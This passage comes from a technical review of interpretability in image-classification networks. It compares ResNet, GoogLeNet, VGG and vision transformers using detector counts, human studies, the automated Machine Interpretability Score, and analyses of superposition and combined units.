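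Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose that the blocks within one stage of a residual network all estimate the same features, with each block improving on the previous block's estimate. New kinds of features would then appear mainly between stages, where the number of channels changes. If so, ResNet-152's depth is a less obvious reason for its many detectors than it would be if each layer built new concepts from those of the layer before.

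Some of their evidence comes from earlier experiments in which researchers removed or reordered parts of trained networks. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network raised its error on CIFAR-10 to around 90%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. Removing a block from a residual network usually did little harm, and even shuffling blocks within a stage often raised the error only slightly. The residual network results are hard to explain if each block needs the finished features of the previous one.

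Greff and colleagues also tested their account on ResNet-50 with 5,000 images. If $a_i^k$ is the activation of unit $i$ after block $k$ of a stage and $A_i$ is the value that the unit is heading towards, refinement implies that the estimates are right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. This is weaker support than it seems, because a sum of random updates with an average of zero would also keep its average and get closer to its final value with every step. The test failed in the fourth and last stage, where Network Dissection counted ResNet's detectors, because the earlier blocks gave values that were too low.

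Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more precise meaning. If a block makes only a small change $F(\mathbf{h})$ to its input $\mathbf{h}$, the network's loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes by approximately

$$F(\mathbf{h}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{h}}.$$

The derivative points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it should make each block move the signal in roughly the opposite direction. In four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the blocks did this on average, and the effect was clearest in the later blocks.

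Two of these networks have no layers with weights between their stages. In these, the first few blocks changed the signal by up to twice its own size, and removing the very first block drastically reduced accuracy. Most of the later blocks changed the signal little and could be removed with little loss of accuracy. In the two networks that have convolutions between stages, as ResNet-152 does, no single block was as important. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the layers between stages form most of the new representations in those two networks.

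On this account, ResNet-152 has far fewer levels of features than layers. It has only four stages, and the third contains 36 of its 50 blocks. Its lead over VGG-16 would then be hard to attribute to 152 successive steps of combining concepts. Refinement could still add detectors by sharpening the responses of existing units. For example, a unit would start to count as a detector if later blocks raised its IoU with "dog" from 0.035 to 0.045. These studies measured errors and the size of changes rather than concepts, so they do not show how often this happens.

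#### Features in ResNet18's skip path

*Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) examines what single channels respond to before and after a block. For each channel, Longon generated one artificial image that maximizes the incoming value and another that maximizes the value the block adds. The ratio of the channel's final activation for the first image to that for the second shows which source dominates. A high ratio means that the incoming feature passes through the block mostly unchanged, and a low ratio means that the block overwrites it. A ratio near 1 means that the channel responds to both features about equally.

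Longon found the whole range in the middle of the network. Where features passed through, the block's weights for that channel tended to be small, so the block added little. But in the last block every channel had a ratio below about 0.25. Its units respond mainly to what that block adds, so they may be more like ordinary filter outputs than the running-sum formula suggests. The failed test in the last stage of ResNet-50 fits this, since values that are too low early in the stage leave the later blocks with much to add.

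This does not necessarily contradict refinement. Longon notes that in the last block the incoming feature and the one added to it have often converged, so some channels that look overwritten may be getting a stronger version of the same feature. It is also unknown whether ResNet-152 behaves like the much smaller ResNet.

Addition can also build a more general feature from two narrower ones. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) looked for channels whose incoming value responds to a small version of a pattern and to which the block adds a response to a larger version, so that the sum responds to both. About 18% of the channels in each of two middle blocks met the criteria (23 of 128 and 46 of 256).

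Such a unit could have a higher IoU, because its mask would cover both small and large examples of a concept. But no channel in the last stage met the criteria, so any benefit to the detectors there must be indirect. The criteria also rely on artificial images. When Longon replaced the activations of the channels that met the criteria with their averages, recognition of enlarged photographs worsened slightly more than with randomly chosen channels.

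### Why might ResNet lead despite batch normalization?

A wide layer can lose many detectors without losing many concepts. This example uses the chance model from the comparison of the five networks, with 100 equally likely concepts, and assumes that batch normalization halves the share of units that are detectors, from 40% to 20%.

| Units in the layer | Expected unique detectors at 40% | Expected unique detectors at 20% |
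|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 40 |
| 2,048 | 100 | 98 |

The same damage removes more than a third of the concepts from AlexNet's layer but almost none from ResNet's. Batch normalization could therefore be as harmful in ResNet-152 as in AlexNet without changing ResNet's rank.

In the published counts, a larger share of units are object detectors in ResNet than in AlexNet, for both Places365 and ImageNet, even though ResNet uses batch normalization, which reduces the number of detectors in AlexNet. Either something else in ResNet more than offsets this reduction, or batch normalization has a smaller effect there. Running Network Dissection on VGG-16 with and without batch normalization would show whether the AlexNet result holds in a deeper network.

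The plain and residual 18-layer networks of He and colleagues would be a good pair for testing the effect of skip connections. They have the same widths, both use batch normalization, and their top-1 errors are almost identical, so a difference in their number of unique detectors would be hard to attribute to anything but the skip connections. The 34-layer pair would be less informative because the plain version trained badly.

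## Do people find the deeper networks easier to understand?

The most relevant human study found no evidence that people find deeper networks easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict which images activate single units in nine networks. None of the deeper networks beat GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers with weights and ranks fourth of the five architectures by number of unique detectors.

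The study did not include AlexNet or VGG, and it used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 instead of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161. GoogLeNet is therefore the only one of the five networks in both comparisons.

### What did the participants do?

A participant saw nine images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. Two new images, one from each end of the unit's range, appeared between the two sets. The participant had to pick the one that activates the unit more, but did not have to name what the unit responds to. If the strong images all show striped things and the new images are a zebra and a teapot, most people will pick the zebra. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

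Zimmermann and colleagues sampled 84 units from each network, picking a layer at random and then a unit within it so that wide late layers would not dominate the sample. Thirty people judged each unit and each person completed 40 trials, so each network required $84 \times 30 / 40 = 63$ participants. The team excluded people who answered too quickly or failed obvious test questions. The full dataset has more than 130,000 responses for 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed these checks.

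One version of the task used ImageNet photographs as the reference images. Another used synthetic images, made by adjusting pixels until the unit responded as strongly as possible. Photographs helped people more in every network tested with both, so the results below are for photographs unless stated otherwise.

### How much did the nine networks differ?

Four of the networks vary in depth and width: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Wide ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers. A fifth is a ResNet-50 trained to withstand images altered by an attacker. The study also included ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional design, and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. Two more networks are versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million examples with CLIP, a method that learns to match images with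 their captions.

People scored about 80% on all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. They scored lower on ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet. Scores were unrelated to the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%.

The study was not designed to find small differences. Zimmermann and colleagues considered a gap of at least 10 percentage points practically relevant and chose the number of units accordingly. In their pilot study, scores within a network had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 84 units per network, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two networks is then roughly

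$$1.96 \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{84}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}.$$

The results make a large benefit from depth unlikely, but the study could have missed a difference of two or three points in either direction between DenseNet-201 and GoogLeNet. The same applies to width, where the cleanest comparison is between ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50.

The sampling also differed slightly between networks. The team drew units only from the outputs of the Inception modules in GoogLeNet, but also drew from layers inside the blocks in the other convolutional networks. These inner layers included normalization layers, which scored slightly lower in later work.

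### What happens with harder image pairs?

A score of 80% on the standard task shows only that people understand a unit's response to the top 0.02% of images. The image that activates the unit more comes from ranks 181 to 200 among ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, and the reference images rank even higher.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme test images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic reference images they fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the standard task were not reliably among the easier ones in the harder versions.

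The 99th percentile is less extreme than it sounds, since about 12,000 images activate the unit more strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task might be unfair because a unit could respond to one thing at its highest activations and another at lower ones. They found that the distribution of activations declines smoothly, without separate peaks, and take this as evidence that the unit behaves similarly throughout. A smooth decline doesn't guarantee this, however. The AlexNet unit that Gale and colleagues examined responded almost only to monarch butterflies at its highest activations and mostly to other things at lower ones.

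Since only two networks were tested this way, and both are ResNets, it is unknown whether GoogLeNet would keep its position on harder pairs.

### Are later layers easier to understand?

In most of the nine networks, a layer's position was a poor predictor of how well people understood its units. But in the two CLIP-trained networks, later layers scored clearly higher. The correlation was much weaker in the same two designs trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to understand and early ones harder.

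This is consistent with the finding that object detectors are concentrated in late layers. A unit for red things and a unit for dogs can be equally easy to recognise, so a network's scores can stay the same across layers even if early layers detect colours and later ones detect objects. The test was also fairly weak, because 84 units spread over dozens of layers leave only a few per layer.

### Replacing the participants with a model

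The 2023 study cost about $12,000, and testing every unit in GoogLeNet alone would have cost about twice as much. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) replaces the participants with DreamSim, a model tuned to match human judgments of how similar two images look.

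Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating reference images and $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones. The two test images are $q^+$, which activates the unit strongly, and $q^-$, which activates it weakly. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity between a test image $q$ and the images in a set $E$, then

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

measures how much more $q$ resembles the strong images than the weak ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

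$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ sets how quickly a difference in similarity leads to a confident choice. The MIS is the average of $p$ over $N = 20$ such tasks:

$$\mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

The paper gives $\alpha = 0.16$, which cannot be right for the formula as printed. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so the difference in square brackets is at most 4. Multiplying it by 0.16 would limit the MIS to 0.65, yet the reported averages are between 0.80 and 0.91. The similarities were probably divided by 0.16, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 6.25$.

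Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.55 to the strong images and 0.30 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.30 and 0.40. Then $\Delta(q^+) = 0.25$ and $\Delta(q^-) = -0.10$. The difference is 0.35, so $p = \sigma(6.25 \times 0.35) \approx 0.90$.

#### Does the score match human answers?

For single units, the correlation between the MIS and the human scores from 2023 was 0.80. This is close to the highest correlation possible, because the human scores are noisy, with only 30 answers per unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that this noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.82.

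The correlation for network averages was 0.98. This probably makes the method look better than it is, because the figure covers 14 experimental conditions rather than nine networks. Two networks appear several times with different settings, and if these include the harder image pairs, the scores vary far more than between architectures.

A better test used units that nobody had rated yet. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the team picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and ran the human task on them with 236 new participants. People did best on the units with the highest MIS, worst on those with the lowest, and in between on randomly chosen ones. The correlation between the MIS and the new human scores was 0.85.

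### What does the automatic score show across 835 networks?

Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, 0.908, followed by ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, so the deepest of these four networks had the lowest average among them.

The 835 networks also include VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, but not AlexNet. The paper does not list the average MIS of these three, but they must be lower than GoogLeNet's, which was the highest of all 835. GoogLeNet also has the fewest unique detectors of these four networks.

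The best-understood units are about equally clear in every network. The averages differ mostly because some networks have many units with scores close to chance. A network with many such units can rank low even if its other units are as clear as GoogLeNet's.

#### Accuracy

More accurate networks tended to have a lower average MIS, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 study found no relationship between accuracy and interpretability when photographs were the reference images, but it tested only nine networks.

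Part of this correlation may come from differences in design, because newer designs such as vision transformers are often more accurate and may be harder to understand for reasons unrelated to accuracy. However, the same pattern appeared while a single ResNet-50 was training. Its average MIS rose to about 0.93 in the first of 100 passes through the training images, then fell while accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

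Higher accuracy also doesn't always mean lower interpretability. One variant of ResNet-50 has an average MIS of 0.901, almost the same as GoogLeNet's, but its accuracy is 81.2%, compared with 69.2% for GoogLeNet.

#### Depth and width

Within a network, the average MIS starts high, falls over the first fifth of the layers, rises steadily after that and drops again in the last tenth. Wider layers also tend to score higher than narrower ones in the same network. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that making layers wider, rather than adding more of them, could make a network easier to understand.

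The correlations behind these findings look strong in the main text because they compare averages over groups of layers, which removes most of the scatter. Correlations across individual layers, given in the appendix, are much weaker:

| Layer type | Property | Correlation across groups of layers | Correlation across individual layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | Position | 0.85 | 0.43 |
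| Convolutional and linear | Relative width | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Batch normalization | Position | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Batch normalization | Relative width | 0.50 | 0.10 |

This helps explain why the 2023 study found so little. A moderate trend that changes direction twice is hard to detect when testing only a few units per layer.

The width result is also hard to interpret because later layers are wider in most convolutional networks, so width is confounded with position, much as it is with depth in the ranking by unique detectors. Wide ResNet-50 also has a slightly lower average than ResNet-50, although the width result hints that it should be higher.

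All of this concerns a layer's position within its network. The data allow a better comparison for the effect of total depth, since the 835 networks include VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers. They also include VGG-16 with and without batch normalization. The paper does not compare the VGG networks with each other.

#### Layer type

Linear (fully connected) layers had the highest average MIS. Convolutional layers came next, followed by batch normalization and then layer normalization, a related method common in transformers. The differences were small but statistically significant.

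The gap between convolution and batch normalization is odd, because a normalization layer directly after a convolution must have the same MIS as that convolution. In a trained network, batch normalization only rescales and shifts each unit's activations, so it keeps the order of the images, or reverses it if the scaling factor is negative. Reversing the order doesn't change the MIS, because the formula gives the same result when the strong and weak images are swapped.

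The gap must therefore come from networks that put normalization elsewhere, or from differences between the networks that contain each type of layer. DenseNet, for example, normalizes all the maps collected so far in a block before each new convolution. If the average covers every normalization layer, it includes a map from the start of a block again at each later layer, so DenseNet's average is hard to compare with a plain stack's.

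Layer type could also give GoogLeNet a small advantage, because the original version has no batch normalization layers to lower its average. But that difference cannot explain GoogLeNet's lead over VGG-16, which also has none.

### Can people pass the test without understanding the unit?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that people can solve the 2023 task by elimination. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and so does one of the two test images, a participant can correctly choose the other without knowing what the unit responds to.

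To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people with no other way to solve the task should have scored 50%.

| Network | Score in the 2023 study | Score with uninformative images (95% confidence interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
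| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% (58.1–62.0%) | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% (51.3–55.9%) | about 26 points |

People scored above chance on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. Their raw score was higher on ResNet-50, but they gained more over the network's own baseline on ViT-B/32, so correcting for the baseline reverses the order. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it.

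Subtraction is not the only reasonable correction, though, and the reversal depends on it. Suppose people understand the unit in a share $k$ of the trials and always answer those correctly. In the remaining trials they do as well as with uninformative images, where their score is $b$. Their total score is then $S = k + (1 - k)b$, which gives

$$k = \frac{S - b}{1 - b}.$$

This works out at $0.23/0.40 \approx 0.58$ for ResNet-50 and $0.264/0.464 \approx 0.57$ for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. Either way, the differences are small compared with the margin of error in the 2023 study. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the original ranking of the two networks, but it does not establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

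The MIS has the same weakness, because its formula also uses the weak images. Suppose the strong reference images are uninformative, so both test images have a similarity of 0.30 to them. If $q^-$ has a similarity of 0.55 to the weak images and $q^+$ has 0.30, then $\Delta(q^+) = 0$ and $\Delta(q^-) = -0.25$, which gives $p \approx 0.83$. The unit would look easy to understand even though the reference images don't show what activates it.

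Colin and colleagues measured the baseline for only two networks, neither of them GoogLeNet, so correcting for the baseline could increase GoogLeNet's lead or remove it.

### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In both, participants first see a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature responds in each photograph. A sparse autoencoder found the features, which are mixtures of units in the network's last layer.

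In the localizability task, people click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. Let $p$ be the share of the photograph's pixels where the feature responds no more strongly than at the click, and $p_\mu$ the same share for a pixel with the average response. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

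If the average response lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 35th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but this is only approximately true. For a random click, $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the expected score is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.40 in this example.

In the semanticity task, people describe the feature in a short phrase. The plausibility score is how well the phrase fits the image regions where the feature is strongest, as rated by a model that compares images with text. The chance level for this score is 0.19. The agreement score is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured by a language model.

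The analysis covers six vision transformers and 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, meaning networks trained on broad data for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone.

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
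|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better on localizability, plausibility and agreement than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement, so people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they understand a feature.

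None of these networks is convolutional, so the results don't show how ResNet compares with GoogLeNet. The comparison between ViT-S and ViT-B comes closest to testing the effect of size. Both have the same number of layers, but ViT-S has 384 units per layer and ViT-B has 768. ViT-B scored higher on localizability and agreement, and almost the same on plausibility. However, this is only one pair, and the autoencoder for ViT-B also had twice as many features.

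Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, because none of the correlations they tested was significant. This is weak evidence, since they tested only six networks. Their correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, close to the roughly −0.5 that Zimmermann and colleagues found for the MIS across 835 networks, so the two studies may well agree.

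A better predictor was how concentrated a feature's responses are within the image. Colin and colleagues measured this with

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_1 / \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the heatmap's values at its $n$ pixels, $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_1$ is their sum and $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. A four-pixel heatmap with the values 1, 0, 0, 0 gives $H = 1$, and one with four equal values gives $H = 0$. Networks with higher average $H$ had higher localizability, with a correlation of 0.91.

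In 2023, by contrast, Zimmermann and colleagues found no clear relationship between a unit's score and the local contrast in its activation maps. That test compared units within networks, and participants only had to choose between whole images. A concentrated response probably helps more when people have to point to where it is.

### Why do these scores disagree with the number of unique detectors?

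The human scores and the MIS are averages over units, so they don't measure how many different concepts the units cover. In this made-up example, people always answer correctly for a clear unit and guess for an incomprehensible one.

| Layer | What its 100 units respond to | Average human score | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 100 clearly respond to dogs | 100% | 1 |
| B | 50 clearly respond to 50 different objects, 50 to nothing recognisable | 75% | 50 |

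One layer can have a higher average score while another has more unique detectors. The difference matters for ResNet-152 because most of its object detectors are duplicates, which can raise the average score but don't add to the number of unique detectors. Incomprehensible units lower the average but don't reduce the number of unique detectors, so a wide layer can contain many of them and still rank first in Network Dissection.

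The human task also needs no fixed list of concepts, so a unit that responds to something Broden does not label, such as the corner of a room, can get a perfect score if people notice the pattern. Colin and colleagues also raise this limit of Broden, and add that a unit that matches a labelled concept is not necessarily easy to understand.

The measures also cover different layers. The ranking by unique detectors uses only one late layer per network, while the 2023 study and the MIS use layers throughout each network. The wider coverage may help GoogLeNet, since many of its best-matching units for common objects are two modules before the last one.

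An average score would be more fairly compared with the share of units that are detectors than with the number of unique detectors, because the average and the share both count duplicates as successes. For objects, that share has been published only for AlexNet and ResNet-152. AlexNet is in neither the 2023 study nor the set of 835 networks, so even this comparison is not yet possible.

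## Does a network with fewer detectors represent fewer concepts?

A network with fewer detectors does not necessarily represent fewer concepts, because a layer can represent a concept with several units even if no single unit matches it. Rotating AlexNet's units removed 80% of its unique detectors but none of the information in the layer. Ordinary training also spreads concepts over several units. In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi found that a learned combination of units outlined concepts at least twice as well, on average, as the best single unit. A network with few unique detectors may therefore lack concepts, or it may represent them with combinations of units, which Network Dissection does not count.

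### How can two units store three features?

Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has units. Suppose unit 1 responds to dogs and bricks, and unit 2 responds to wheels and bricks. If their activations are $u_1$ and $u_2$, the next layer can recover all three features:

$$\text{dog} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2), \qquad \text{wheel} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 - u_1), \qquad \text{brick} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 1).$$

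| In the image | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Dog | Wheel | Brick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brick | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are correct. In the last row, a dog and a wheel at the same position produce the same activations as a brick, so the next layer processes them as a brick. This matters little if the features rarely coincide. If dogs and wheels appear independently, the error affects 1% of dogs when each feature appears at 1% of positions, and 30% when each appears at 30%.

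Network Dissection gives each unit one label, so it can find at most two of these three concepts. If both units match bricks best, it finds only one.

A low count can also have a more harmless cause, a compositional code, in which independent features combine to describe an object. An essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes this from superposition. For example, to represent every combination of four colours and four shapes, a layer with one unit per coloured shape needs 16 units. A layer with separate units for colours and shapes needs only eight, and a red triangle activates the units for "red" and "triangle". This layer can represent the same 16 objects with half as many detectors, and each unit is still easy to label. According to the essay, a network can use both composition and superposition, but there is a trade-off between them.

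Fong and Vedaldi argue that some concepts must share units, because a layer usually has far fewer units than the number of concepts a network needs. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so most of those concepts cannot have their own unit. The argument is weaker for the last stages of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, which have more units than Broden has concepts. But a network may also need many features that Broden does not name.

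### Single units against learned combinations

Fong and Vedaldi used Broden to compare the best single unit for each concept with a weighted combination of all units in the layer. They studied all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the last convolutional layers of several other networks, including VGG-16 and GoogLeNet but not ResNet or DenseNet.

In the first of two tasks, the units had to outline a concept. As in Network Dissection, a unit counts as active at a position if its activation is in its top 0.5%. For each concept, training finds a weight $w_k$ for every unit $k$, and the combination predicts the concept wherever

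$$\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}(a_k > T_k) > 0,$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 1.5 for a fur unit, 1 for a leg unit and −2 for a wool unit. A position where the fur and leg units are active gets 2.5 and counts as dog. If the fur, leg and wool units are all active, the sum is 0.5, which still counts, but fur and wool without legs give −0.5, which does not. A single unit cannot use evidence against a concept in this way.

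The second task was to decide whether an image contains the concept. The combination used each unit's average activation over the image. Half of the test images contained the concept. Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights on one set of images and measured the results on another, so overfitting to the training images could not inflate the results.

The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit in AlexNet.

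| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Recognising whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A combination of units can always copy the best single unit by giving every other unit a weight of zero, so a worse result points to a problem in fitting the weights. The falling numbers in the first row may therefore reflect this problem rather than single units that match concepts better in later layers. Fong and Vedaldi trace the combinations' failures to concepts with few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, and to objects that cover less than 1% of an image. Small objects are especially hard to outline in late layers because the activation maps are coarse.

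A weakness of the outlining task is that it uses only images that contain the concept, so it does not penalise combinations that also respond to images without the concept. Its IoU scores are therefore not comparable with those of Network Dissection, and the 0.04 cut-off does not apply to them. The recognition task does penalise these false alarms, and combinations still performed better on it for 85 to 90% of concepts.

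#### How many units does a concept need?

To find out how many units contribute, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights in AlexNet's conv5 and refitted their weights. For outlining, performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For recognition, scenes needed about 15 units, and most other categories levelled off by 50. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) uses 16 units per object concept as one of its baselines.

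Most concepts thus involve few of the layer's 256 units, while colours involve half of them. A late layer with few colour detectors can still carry much information about colour.

Single units still matter in these combinations. In conv5, a unit's own IoU with a concept correlated significantly with its weight in the combination for 82% of the concepts, compared with 47% in conv1. A Network Dissection label therefore often identifies one of the main contributors to a concept, even if it misses the others.

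Units also contribute to several concepts. About 15% of conv1 units were the best single match for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task. Some of this sharing is unavoidable, because the task has 682 concepts, more than the number of units in any layer. Sharing also doesn't always mean superposition. One conv5 unit responds to sheep, horses and cows, most strongly on their torsos. It may detect the torso of a grazing animal, a single feature that has no Broden label.

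#### Does the ranking of the networks change?

Comparing combinations of units does not settle whether VGG-16 or GoogLeNet represents more concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that VGG-16 did better at the last convolutional layer, which matches the ranking by unique detectors. They attribute this to resolution, because GoogLeNet's last maps are 7×7 and VGG-16's are 14×14. GoogLeNet's inception_4e, two modules earlier, also has 14×14 maps, and its combinations outperformed VGG-16's when both networks were trained on ImageNet. That module also contains most of GoogLeNet's best single units for common objects, so GoogLeNet's fourth place in the ranking may reflect the choice of layer more than the concepts the network represents.

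The change is bigger among AlexNets trained in different ways. Fong and Vedaldi included five trained without human labels, for example by predicting the sounds that accompany an image. Such networks have few object detectors. In these five, combinations of units were five to six times as good as the best single unit, compared with two to four times as good in the networks trained on labelled images.

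| Training | Gain from combining units | Best single unit, as a share of the combination's score |
|---|---|---|
| With human labels | 2–4 times | 25–50% |
| Without human labels | 5–6 times | 17–20% |

The last column is calculated from the gains. For example, if a labelled network's single-unit score is six times that of an unlabelled one, and their gains from combining units are 3 and 5.5 respectively, the ratio falls from 6 to about 3.3. Counting single units therefore exaggerates how much less the unlabelled networks represent, but they may still represent less.

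### Do people find combinations easier to understand?

*Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) found that people recognised the images for a combination of units more reliably than those for a single unit. The study tested 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet-50, and one combination derived from each unit.

To find the combinations, they used non-negative matrix factorization. It starts from a table $A$ with one row per image and one column per unit, and approximates the table by a few recurring patterns:

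$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0, \quad W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of activation across the units, and $U$ gives the strength of each pattern in each image. In this made-up example, three images activate three units:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Strength of pattern (2, 0, 1) | Strength of pattern (0, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
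| Large dog | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 3 responds to dogs and wheels, but each pattern responds to only one of the two. For each unit, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, looked for patterns in them, and chose the pattern that was most often the strongest.

The task was much like the one Zimmermann and colleagues used in 2023, and each participant judged either single units or combinations. Of the 560 participants in three experiments, 393 passed the attention checks, and they gave 15,720 answers.

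People did significantly better with combinations in all three experiments, and the advantage grew towards the later layers. This matters for the ranking of the five networks because Zhou and colleagues counted detectors in late layers, where single units appear to miss the most of what the layer represents.

The second experiment used weakly activating images from the same classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes where that was impossible, to make it harder to answer by elimination. Scores for single units in the last stage of ResNet-50 dropped sharply, so some late units may have looked clear in the first experiment only because their weakly activating images were easy to rule out. However, the overall difference between the first two experiments was not statistically significant.

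The way patterns were selected probably favours the combinations. Choosing the most common pattern in a unit's 300 strongest images picks out the largest group of similar images, and similar images make the task easier. The researchers regard the task as a loose proxy for interpretability, because it measures how visually coherent a set of images is.

They also tested whether the network uses the combinations by setting either the unit or the combination to zero and measuring the drop in the score for the image's class. Removing the combination caused the larger drop in all but one group of layers, and the difference grew with depth. This is good evidence that the combinations matter to the network's predictions, but weaker evidence that they are its natural features. A handful of patterns has to account for a whole layer's activations, so one pattern will usually carry more of the signal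 than one unit does.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), a revised version of the study, adds VGG-16. Superposition had a stronger effect in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16, so which network ranked higher depended on whether people judged single units or combinations of units. A shortage of units can't easily explain this, because the last stage of ResNet-50 has four times as many units as VGG-16's. If ResNet-152 resembles ResNet-50 in this respect, Network Dissection misses more of what it represents than of what VGG-16 does, and counting combinations would widen ResNet's lead.

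### Sparse autoencoders in GoogLeNet

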